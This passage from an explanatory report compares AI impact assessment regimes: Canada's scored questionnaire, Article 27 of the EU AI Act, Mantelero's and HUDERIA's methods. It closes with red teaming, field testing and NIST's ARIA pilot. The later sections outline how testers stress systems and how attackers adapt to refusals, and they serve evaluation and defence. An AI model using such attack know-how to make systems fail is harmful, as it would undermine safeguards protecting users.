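Suppose the regional authority with the tool for ranking job applicants were a Canadian federal department. Its answers give a raw impact score of 54% and a mitigation score of 82%. Because 82% is above the threshold, the current score is 54 × 0.85 = 45.9%, and the tool drops from level III to level II. (The Secretariat does not specify whether it means 15% of the score or 15 percentage points. The second reading would give 39%, which is also level II.)

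After the change, the department would still need peer review by one expert, as the Government of Canada (2025) confirms in its guide to peer review. It would also still need the group analysis, the notice and the explanation with each refusal. Under the 2023 text, it would no longer need the deputy head's approval, staff training courses, the additional published documentation or a human to make the final decision.

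That last duty matters most here. Recruiters read only the top 5,000 of 20,000 applications. At level II, the tool's cut-off can reject the other 15,000 without anyone reading them. At level III, the department would have to find people to decide on them, which would take 1,000 hours at four minutes each.

A mitigation score of 82% is about 63 points out of 77, and the threshold is 62. Two fewer points would put the tool back in level III and bring back the 1,000 hours. A project team that sees a draft score of 61 has a strong reason to add one more safeguard, and it will probably choose the cheapest. The team can reach the threshold without consulting anyone, because de-risking measures alone are worth up to 67 points, or 87% of the maximum.

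The mitigation questions, as described, are also mainly about processes, such as audit trails, a completed privacy assessment and procedures for checking that data is representative. A department could plausibly earn points for having a bias test even if the tool did badly on it, as the ranking tool did in its trial with career breaks.

The deduction changes the level only for some systems. If the 15% is a share of the score, it lowers the level for raw scores of roughly 26% to 29%, 51% to 58%, and 76% to 88%. A system at 40% stays in level II either way. A system at 60% drops to 51% and stays in level III, so its owner may be tempted to change a few risk answers to reach level II.

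The rule is defensible because good safeguards make a system less dangerous, and a department that gets no credit for them may do only the minimum. The discount is also modest and cannot move a system down more than one level. But it is strange that a reward for safeguards can remove the most important one, the requirement for a human decision. The Treasury Board could keep the incentive and avoid this result by using the raw score to set requirements for human decisions and senior approval, and the discounted score for everything else.

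### Published assessments and what they contain

Departments were slow to start using the tool. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early Research Money article, cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. The researcher Fenwick McKelvey told Research Money that a questionnaire may be a limited way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation.

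The number of published assessments then grew gradually. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question (*CIMM*, 2023). The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 across the federal government in August 2024.

It is hard to know how many assessments there should have been. In GRIP's interview *Transcript*, Stephen Burt, the government's chief data officer, says that the first federal AI register, published in late 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, and that this is an underestimate. About 39% of them, or roughly 160, were in use. Comparing that number with the 22 assessments would be unfair to the departments, because the register is more recent and many of its systems make no decisions about people. Nearly 90% are tools for public servants, although some of these could help an officer decide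 a claim. An auditor would have to go through the register system by system to find the missing assessments.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload shows the effect of a low score. The raw score is 30 and the mitigation score is 29. The current score is also 30, so the department received no reduction for mitigation, and the system is in level I. The form therefore lists no peer review, no group analysis and no notice to clients. The public can still read and dispute the answers behind that result.

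Researchers have found the published forms useful. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada*, Daly (2023) used them along with web searches to establish what departments were doing with AI, and concluded that the truth lay between utopian and dystopian accounts. Daly found that the government was then a long way from letting machine learning decide whether a marriage was genuine or a taxpayer compliant. The study describes the systems but does not test whether the assessments improved them.

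Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* criticized the process for unclear publication timing and too little thought about why departments wanted to automate. The report is a consultation paper by the Secretariat's staff and does not represent the government's official view. The amendments of April 2023 added questions on the reasons for automation and on the effects on people with disabilities.

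### The latest review of the directive

The fourth review ended with amendments on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the aims as more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger accountability of senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. The current questionnaire has 21 more questions than the 51 on risk and 34 on mitigation reported in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a presentation from the start of the consultation. It also gives departments more space to describe impacts in their own words.

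The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposes that departments keep records of complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these to correct it. An assistant deputy minister would approve a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary. These changes would give the Secretariat regular information about compliance, whereas the 2023 text relied largely on departments to publish their own results.

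Other parts of the draft loosened the directive. Officials proposed to drop the duty to release source code that the government owns. They also removed the section on consequences for breaking the directive, although the Treasury Board would keep its powers under the Financial Administration Act. Those powers are broad, but the 2023 text let the Treasury Board choose a suitable measure in each case. A department that skips an assessment therefore cannot predict the consequences, and may reasonably guess that they will be minor.

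Officials also asked whether the government should ban some uses, such as emotion recognition or scoring people on their social behaviour. Burt told GRIP that there was a lot of appetite for bans but "absolutely zero consensus" on which uses to include, so the government put off the decision. Burt expects the fifth review to be more fundamental because generative AI has many more applications. A questionnaire that asks about one administrative decision at a time may not suit a general-purpose assistant that an officer uses for twenty tasks in a day.

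### An international standard without a score

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, instead gives any organisation guidance on how to assess an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. The organisation first decides when it needs an assessment, which uses it considers sensitive, and who will carry out and approve the work. The assessors then describe the system, its data and model, the setting in which people will use it, and the parties it may affect. They record likely benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures the organisation will take. Management reviews the result, and the organisation updates the assessment as the system changes.

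ISO/IEC 42005 does not prescribe a score and leaves organisations to set their own scales and thresholds. It helps organisations carry out the impact assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but they cannot obtain a certificate for following ISO/IEC 42005 alone, because it consists of recommendations.

The advantage of the open format for the ranking tool is that an assessor who starts with the people affected might well think of applicants with career breaks, or of other employers using the same model. A fixed form for every kind of government decision has to ask more general questions. The disadvantage of the open format is that the answers don't automatically trigger any requirements. Under Canada's directive, a score of 51% means that a human must decide, whatever the project team would prefer. Under ISO/IEC 42005, the authority could identify the same risk, describe it well, and have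 its own managers approve the tool unchanged, without having to publish anything.

Combining a scored questionnaire with an open assessment seems better than using either alone. The score would set minimum duties that the department could not negotiate, and the open assessment would look for harms that the form's designers had not thought of. Canada partly does this through peer reviews and free-text answers, but neither can raise the impact level of a system that has scored too low.

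### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, raise a more basic objection that applies to both scored and open assessments. Drawing on the history of impact assessment in other fields, they argue that an "impact" is something people construct in order to evaluate a project. To assess harm to a person, somebody has to turn it into something an organisation can describe, compare and act on, and whoever does so helps decide which harms will count. Metcalf and colleagues worry that organisations will choose metrics that suit them but are far removed from the harms people suffer.

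The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that limits the gap in a face recognition model's predictive quality between young Black women and older white men to 10%. The company can measure the gap and report that it has met the target, but the metric leaves out the distress of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise, and any money that person loses as a result. In the ranking example, the authority's 80% rule for career breaks has the same weakness. It only compares rates, so a tool could pass while ranking several hundred good applications far too low.

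One reply is that every regulator uses imperfect measures, and critics can challenge a published one. Another is that in Canada the Secretariat writes the questions and the department only answers them, which prevents a project team from defining an awkward harm so that it doesn't count. This does little for the clients, however, who enter the scoring mainly through four consultation questions worth 10 points. The department can also consult federal colleagues instead of anyone the system will affect.

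Metcalf and colleagues would keep impact assessment, but recommend that organisations define impacts as close as possible to real harms and involve affected communities and several kinds of expertise. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) develops these ideas into ten components for judging any assessment process, including public access, public consultation, the choice of assessors, and redress for harm. Canada does well on public access but is weaker on consultation. It is also weaker on the choice of assessors, because the department that wants the system also assesses it. Redress depends on the appeals the underlying programme already offers.

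Consultation has costs too, and it may change nothing. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, discuss a community-based assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José, California, during which a front-page article broke the news of the pilot. They ask who pays for such work and how an organisation responds to the evidence. The second question is harder, because an assessment can involve the right people and still be ignored.

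### Whether organisations will just fill in the form

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst considers that risk in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst distinguishes two goals for a law that requires assessments. The first is to make firms think about social impacts early and reduce them. The second is to produce a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from.

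Selbst expects the first goal to be difficult, at least in the short term. Only the firm knows its system well enough to assess it, so the law has to give the firm considerable discretion. Managers will use that discretion under pressure to make money and avoid liability. They may ask what the form requires, have a lawyer word the answers safely, and carry on as before. But the second goal does not need full compliance. Even a reluctant firm will reveal something about which tests it runs and which harms it considers, and a regulator who reads many such records can write better rules. Selbst also hopes that the habit of documentation will gradually change the industry's culture.

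Canada's experience supports the second half of this argument better than the first. Officials used published assessments to help assemble the AI register, Daly used them to map what departments were doing, and the directive's regular reviews have led to new questions and duties. There is much less evidence that a department redesigned or dropped a system because of its score. Departments differ from firms, but a project manager with a launch date has similar reasons to want a level II rating.

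The record is only useful if it is honest and reasonably complete, and Canada's scoring rules make that less likely. A regulator cannot tell from a low risk score whether the department investigated the risk and found it small or did not know. If enough departments aim for 62 mitigation points, the published scores will become a poor guide to which systems are dangerous. The written answers would be more informative than the scores, provided someone at the Secretariat reads them and can ask for the evidence behind them.

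## Impact assessment of fundamental rights

The EU AI Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system before they start using it, but the assessment does not produce a score. Under Article 27, the deployer carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how its use of the system could affect rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, data protection and the right to a fair trial. The deployer then sends the result to a regulator.

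### Which deployers owe an assessment

*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how their high-risk AI systems could affect fundamental rights. A private hospital that treats public patients is one example. The requirement covers all high-risk systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, must also assess that system.

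The regional authority therefore has to assess its tool for ranking job applicants, while a department store that buys the same tool does not, although an unfair rejection harms its applicants just as much. A bank has to assess its credit scoring but not the ranking of its own job applicants. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, counts this limited scope among the article's weaknesses. The limit makes sense for welfare or policing, where people cannot choose another provider. It is harder to defend for recruitment, which Annex III treats as high-risk whoever the employer is.

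### The six elements and the draft template

Article 27(1) lists what the assessment must contain. The right-hand column shows what the regional authority might write.

| Element | Regional authority's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | The tool ranks 20,000 applications a year; recruiters normally read the top 5,000 |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | Every recruitment round for three years |
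| (c) The categories of people likely to be affected | All applicants, especially those with career breaks or disabilities |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information | People with career breaks reach the top quarter at a rate of 18%, against 26% for others |
| (e) How human oversight will work, according to the instructions for use | Recruiters can override the ranking |
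| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Suspend the ranking, reread the applications, and have a named official hear complaints |

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for these assessments. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the template follows the structure of Article 27(1) and includes questions to guide the deployer. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission plans to offer it as an online tool.

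The first element, the description of the process, gives a regulator the means to check the fifth, on human oversight. Recruiters can override the ranking, but they never see 15,000 of the applications. An authority that described its process only as "AI-assisted shortlisting" could complete both elements truthfully and still hide this problem.

The fourth element depends on what the provider discloses. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions covering the system's capabilities, limits and known risks, but a provider may never have tested how the system handles career breaks. The authority found the gap only by running its own trial, and a small municipality might lack the data or staff to do the same.

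The sixth element concerns harm that has already happened. None of the six elements requires the deployer to reduce a risk beforehand or sets a level of risk at which it must abandon the project, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

Many organisations will need guidance on assessing risks to fundamental rights. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several EU countries and found that many did not know how to assess these risks systematically. CSD's slides on the study (2025) report that awareness had grown since FRA's work in 2020, but that existing impact assessments still did not cover these risks systematically. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against reducing the assessment to a checklist.

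### Updates, notice and penalties

The duty applies to the first use of a system. Under Article 27(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a deployer in a similar case may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider has carried out. This saves deployers from repeating work, but it also lets a provider's assessment of its own product replace the deployer's. The deployer must update the information when it "considers" that an element has changed or is out of date. The article sets no fixed interval for updates, so an authority that doesn't hear about a new version of the model may see no reason to make one.

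After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and encloses the completed template. The deployer does not need the regulator's approval. Notification is not required for a system that a regulator has allowed into use early for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Under the Act's 2024 text, a public authority, unlike a bank, must also enter a summary of the findings in a partly public EU database.

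A breach of Article 27 of the AI Act carries no fine of its own. Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, for breaches of the duties it lists. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, an omission Mantelero (2024) notes in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes in the July 2026 amendments, and none of them adds a fine for breaching Article 27.

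Member states can still set penalties for other breaches of the Act, and each state decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies. The penalty for skipping an assessment could therefore differ between France and Poland, and public bodies, which owe most of the assessments, could face none. The Act does better on the other parts of the accountability test because it requires deployers to account to the regulator and specifies the evidence they must provide.

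### The delay to December 2027

Deployers were originally due to start fundamental rights impact assessments on 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

Orrick attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of producing technical standards. That is a good reason to give providers more time, because they need the standards to show that a system complies. A public authority can work out who applies for its jobs without a technical standard, but it does need information from the provider, whose duty to supply it was also postponed. The template was late too, with the draft appearing three and a half months after deployers were first supposed to be using it.

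Sirpa Rautio, FRA's director, was speaking about simplification in general when she said it is welcome, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights". The treatment of older systems gives some grounds for that worry. Orrick explains that a system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the regional authority bought its ranking tool in 2027 and left it unchanged, the tool could rank another 53,000 applications after 2 December 2027 before the duty applied. A bank could use an older, unmodified credit-scoring system indefinitely without coming under the new duties.

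### Rating each right separately

Article 27 requires an assessment of "specific risks of harm" but gives no method for judging how serious they are. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one. His latest version, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), appeared in May as ethics advice for researchers applying for EU funding. It isn't official EU guidance, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the Act.

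Mantelero wants a separate assessment because data protection assessments, which should in theory consider other rights, seldom pay them much attention. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the advice includes examples of AI's effects under 35 articles of the EU Charter. The assessor uses four levels throughout (low, medium, high and very high) and works in this order:

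1. Describe the system and its setting, and identify the rights it may affect.
2. For each right, rate the probability of harm and the exposure, meaning how many of the people concerned it could reach. A table combines the two into a level of likelihood.
3. Rate the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it. A second table combines these into a level of severity.
4. Combine likelihood and severity in a third table, which gives the overall risk to that right.
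5. Choose measures to reduce the risk, then rate the right again to find the residual risk.

The tables combine levels, so the assessor never multiplies numbers. Nor does the assessor average the results across rights. For the ranking tool, the authority might rate two rights like this:

| | Non-discrimination | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The tool marks people down for career breaks | The authority keeps some old applications too long |
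| Probability | High: the fault appeared in the trial | Low: software deletes them automatically |
| Exposure | High: most people with career breaks face worse odds | Low: a few files might escape deletion |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Low** |
| Gravity | High: they lose a chance of a job | Low: nobody uses the files |
| Effort to overcome | High: someone else now has the post | Low: staff delete the files |
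| **Severity** | **High** | **Low** |
| **Overall risk** | **High** | **Low** |

If an official converts the levels into numbers from 1 to 4 and averages them, the high risk counts as 3 and the low risk as 1, so the tool scores 2, or medium. That score describes neither risk, and deleting files on time does not help an applicant whose CV nobody read. If the authority also assessed eight more rights that the tool barely affects, the score would drop to 1.2, and the tool would look almost harmless only because the assessment was more thorough.

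Separate ratings still leave room for judgement, especially about exposure. In the trial, 450 applicants with career breaks reached the top quarter, compared with the 625 expected at equal rates. This shortfall of 175 is about 0.9% of all applicants, or 7% of those with career breaks. The authority could also count all 2,500 people with career breaks, because any of them might face lower odds. A manager who wants a low rating will choose the smallest figure, so the assessment should state which group the authority used and why.

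Measures to protect one right can endanger another. The authority could have recruiters read the 2,050 applications that fell below the cut-off and came from people with career breaks, which would take about 137 hours at four minutes each. To find these applications, it would have to record who had taken a break, and some applicants' reasons would reveal illness or pregnancy. A single score would not show that the measure had lowered the risk of discrimination but raised the risk to data protection.

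Some lawyers object to rating rights at all, because a right is supposed to protect people even when weighing harms against benefits would go against them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible, since the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But the paper also recommends considering severity first, because an extremely severe but very unlikely harm can have a low expected risk, yet the Act treats some impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability.

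Mantelero's method only partly answers the objection. It prevents a good result on data protection from cancelling a bad one on discrimination, but within a single right, low likelihood can still offset high severity. An assessor should therefore report likelihood and severity separately, along with the overall risk. Some questions also need a legal answer. If more women than men take career breaks, the tool may discriminate indirectly on grounds of sex, and the authority would have to justify the practice in law, which a "medium" risk rating would not do.

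### The Catalan tool

Organisations can try this approach with a free program from APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 1.0.0, which APDCAT published on 7 October 2026 for Windows, macOS and Linux. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights, gives each right four risk ratings, enters mitigation measures and obtains a residual risk. The program works in Catalan, Spanish and English and exports the result as a PDF or Word file.

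The program runs on the user's computer and makes no remote connections. APDCAT therefore does not see the answers, which may encourage candour in early drafts but also means that it cannot check them. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. The exported report will not replace the Commission's template once that is final, but a deployer could use the report to prepare the part on specific risks.

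The software follows a model that APDCAT presented to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Mantelero led the working group that developed it, which was part of DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers. The group applied the model to four real cases, from which Mantelero's university concluded that assessors could avoid long checklists. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments, supports this conclusion, since the part on fundamental rights takes up only the last five of its 64 pages. Short forms are easier to finish, but they rely more on the assessor's knowledge of rights, which FRA found to be scarce.

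### HUDERIA and the consultation of affected people

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, offers a broader method called HUDERIA. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and any public or private organisation may use it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) stresses that it is voluntary, even for countries that join the organisation's AI treaty. It has four stages:

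1. **Context-based risk analysis.** A team with mixed expertise describes the system, looks for risk factors in its design and use, and maps who could suffer harm. It makes a first estimate of each harm's scale, scope, reversibility and probability. It then decides whether the project should continue and how much further work it needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team seeks the views of people whom the system may affect.
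3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen and rates the same four variables more carefully.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team prefers avoiding a harm to reducing it, reducing it to restoring people to their earlier position, and restoration to compensation. It also plans how people can obtain a remedy.

The team repeats the review as the system or its setting changes.

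The first stage includes what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions", such as whether existing technology or processes would solve the problem better. Article 27 has no equivalent questions. The ranking tool saves the regional authority about 1,000 hours of reading a year, less than one full-time post. Managers might well decide that hiring a recruiter would be simpler than managing the risk.

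The engagement stage has five steps. The team first identifies the groups the system could affect, especially those most at risk or with the least influence over the design. It then reflects on its own background and the viewpoints it lacks. A recruitment team, for example, might notice that none of its members has taken time off to care for a relative. Finally, the team sets objectives for the consultation, chooses a method that suits the people concerned, and consults them. In the ranking example, the authority could interview past applicants and carers' groups before it signs a contract.

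Article 27 makes none of this compulsory, and Recital 96 of the Act only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups. Mantelero criticises the Act's weak provision for participation, and CECU wants affected people to participate actively in the assessments. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), asked the Commission to consult the public on the template itself. The Commission is doing so until 15 January 2027, but it invited only deployers to test the draft on real systems. The tests may therefore show whether the form is easy to complete without showing whether applicants recognise their own problems in the answers.

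*Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory version of the assessment, which researchers refined with deployers and affected users. Job applicants may still hesitate to criticise an organisation they hope to work for. Working through carers' groups or trade unions would reduce this problem. HUDERIA is no stricter than the Act about participation, since its users decide whether to run the engagement stage and may adopt only the parts they choose.

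Ukraine tested HUDERIA in 2024 and 2025. In *From Treaty to Practice*, Leslie and Klymchuk describe how the country's digital ministry paired each participating company with a mentor who had legal knowledge. The companies' products included video analytics, a career-planning system, a fitness app and a tool that fills in doctors' reports. Participants asked for basic human rights training, help checking compliance with the EU AI Act at the same time, and more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups. In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the services of its AI sandbox, where companies test products under supervision.

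Leslie works at Queen Mary University of London, which helped develop HUDERIA, and Klymchuk advises the Ukrainian government, so neither is disinterested. They describe the pilot as a success but give no measurements of harm and no example of a product that a company changed or abandoned because of the pilot. The participants' request for examples of severity is more informative. It suggests that even companies with mentors were unsure how to tell a grave harm from a moderate one. Every deployer using Mantelero's scales will have to make the same judgement.

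## Red teaming and field testing

An impact assessment predicts how a system might harm people, and testing shows whether the prediction was right. The regional authority had to try its ranking tool on old applications to learn that the tool marks down applicants for career breaks. In red teaming, testers go further and search for ways to make a system fail.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term to the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red teams" to play the Soviet Union. They also point out that the definition in a 2023 presidential executive order does not specify who should test, for which flaws, or what happens to the findings.

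### From a predicted harm to a repeated test

Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions to settle before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. Applied to the ranking tool, the work might go like this:

1. **Choose the harms.** The impact assessment supplies them: lower scores for career breaks or disabilities, invented facts about an applicant, applications written to manipulate the score, and disclosure of someone else's file. For each, the authority defines a failure and decides how many it will tolerate.
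2. **Choose the testers and the rules.** The team might include recruiters, a security specialist and people who have taken career breaks. The rules specify the version under test, the time available and what the testers must leave alone. Tests of AI agents harmed outsiders in 2026, and NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives voluntary advice on such incidents.
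3. **Log every attempt.** The log includes attempts that the system handled well, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without them.
4. **Grade the findings.** Two people separately rate how serious each failure is and how easily someone could repeat it.
5. **Assign an owner and a fix.** Each finding gets a named person and a deadline. A manager who decides to leave a fault unfixed signs for it.
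6. **Test again.** The team repeats the old attempts and adds new ones, both after the fix and after any major change to the system.

The new attempts in the last step matter because a vendor can block the exact inputs in a report without curing the underlying fault.

The authority must also decide how closely to direct its testers. Feffer and colleagues found that precise instructions steer people towards problems the organisation already has in mind, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use. A sensible compromise is to reserve part of the time for whatever the testers want to try, since the impact assessment may have missed something.

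### Experts, the public, software and ordinary users

Expert red teams usually get the most time and the deepest access. Among the exercises Feffer and colleagues examined, two developers reported six to seven months of testing before release, and some experts tested versions without safeguards. Members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, some kept producing one kind of failure because it was easy, so a public exercise can yield hundreds of findings without testing for harder problems.

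Public exercises bring in people a developer would not think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-house teams are often too uniform and tend to use the developer's categories of harm. Its examples include a Singapore exercise on bias across nine countries and languages. A tester who grew up with a stereotype can recognise it in an answer that looks harmless to an engineer elsewhere.

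In automated red teaming, software writes the attempts, varies them and often grades the responses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and hard to scale, and recommends combining automation with human oversight. Automation makes it affordable to retest after every update. But the grading software cannot recognise some kinds of failure, and running thousands more attempts will not reveal them.

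In field testing, ordinary people carry out realistic tasks in a protected setting, without trying to break the system, and evaluators study what happens. *Reality Check* (2025) points out that a developer can hardly anticipate the varied requests of thousands of people, so the model is less likely to have seen the test during training than it is with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

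Field testing can also find faults in how people use a system. A red team that attacked only the ranking model would probably not discover that recruiters leave 15,000 applications unread, but an observer at a mock recruitment round would soon notice it.

### What a failure rate can show

The basic measure is the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Red teamers often call it the attack success rate. If 6 of 300 attempts make the ranking tool fail, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 4.3%. Reporting only "2%" makes the estimate seem much more precise than it is.

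A test with no failures also leaves uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are random and independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

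| Clean random trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The ranking tool would process 100,000 applications in five years. After 300 trials with no observed failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, so the authority still could not rule out 1,000 failures over that period. If the graders notice only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%, which is 1,250 failures.

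The rule also requires the trials to be a random sample of real use. If the authority tests 300 rewordings of one application, it learns little about the other 19,999 it receives in a year. The system must also stay the same, so the count starts again when the vendor changes the model.

None of this protects against someone who is looking for failures. The bound describes the average over random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs, learns from each refusal and can share whatever works. If only one input in a million causes a serious failure, random testing would almost certainly miss it, yet anyone who finds it can use it every time. Even without learning from refusals, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

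An organisation should report the failure rate in ordinary use, measured in random trials, separately from the time and skill a determined team needed to cause a failure.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried combining several kinds of testing in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing to confirm what an application can do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to see how people use it. ARIA does not certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes.

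Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST used three harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks:

- **TV Spoilers:** the application discusses a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** it suggests food that fits the user's diet. This represents risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias.
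- **Pathfinder:** it helps plan a trip. Invented places and impossible routes represent false statements that a model makes with confidence.

NIST uses harmless information, such as how a sitcom ends, as a stand-in for dangerous information. This lets it invite the public and publish its instructions without spreading anything dangerous. The stand-ins are less useful for judging the safeguards that matter most, because developers work much harder to stop a model from helping with weapons than from revealing a plot.

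In model testing, the script for Meal Planner had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, while field testers tried to get useful answers. In the appendix to the pilot report, NIST (2025) counts a violation when an application releases forbidden content or withholds permitted content. This is a good rule because an application could otherwise score perfectly by refusing every request.

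*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three of the applications, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and expert annotations of 196 sessions. It converts answers and annotations to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable for its task. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels.

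| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The table shows how the methods differ. Red teaming gave the worst result for A, field testing for B and scripted prompts for C, so an evaluator who used only one method would have missed the worst result for two of the three applications. The applications cannot be ranked against each other because each did a different task.

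The gap for the meal planner is the hardest to interpret. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have overlooked errors that the annotators caught, that the model may handle scripted single questions badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The first explanation would be worrying for someone with a nut allergy, and the third would mean the test was at fault. The high score also rests on a small sample, and the pilot did not measure uncertainty.

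Taking the highest score is more cautious than averaging, which would have given C only about 4.2. But one small, unrepresentative test can raise the highest score, and that may have happened here.

### Whether another team would get the same result

A failure rate depends on people or software agreeing about what counts as a failure. In the ARIA pilot, seven trained annotators worked through 508 dialogues. Asked whether an application had violated its rules, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times, or 15% of the time.

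In another 223 judgements, the annotator did not reach the question because of an earlier answer. The violation rate is 29% of the clear answers, or 19% of all 964 judgements. NIST also gives a smaller, calibrated set with 49 violations in 267 judgements, or 18%. A company could truthfully quote any of these figures, so a published rate should include its denominator. None of them estimates the failure rate in ordinary use, because some of the dialogues came from people trying to cause violations.

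Red-teaming results also vary with the attack attempts. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attack success rate describes only one session and that an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. They recommend repeating runs to get a rough benchmark and choosing attempts that fit the application's purpose. A banking assistant that passes a general test may still give dangerous advice about loans.

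Their review also contains evidence that fixed tests are incomplete. One method that automatically generated new attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour found substantially more of it than a static test set did, and a test set written for Chinese exposed weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. Neither result shows how many failures remain, because a red team can prove that a fault exists but has no complete list of faults to check its findings against.

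In 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### The public exercise of 2024

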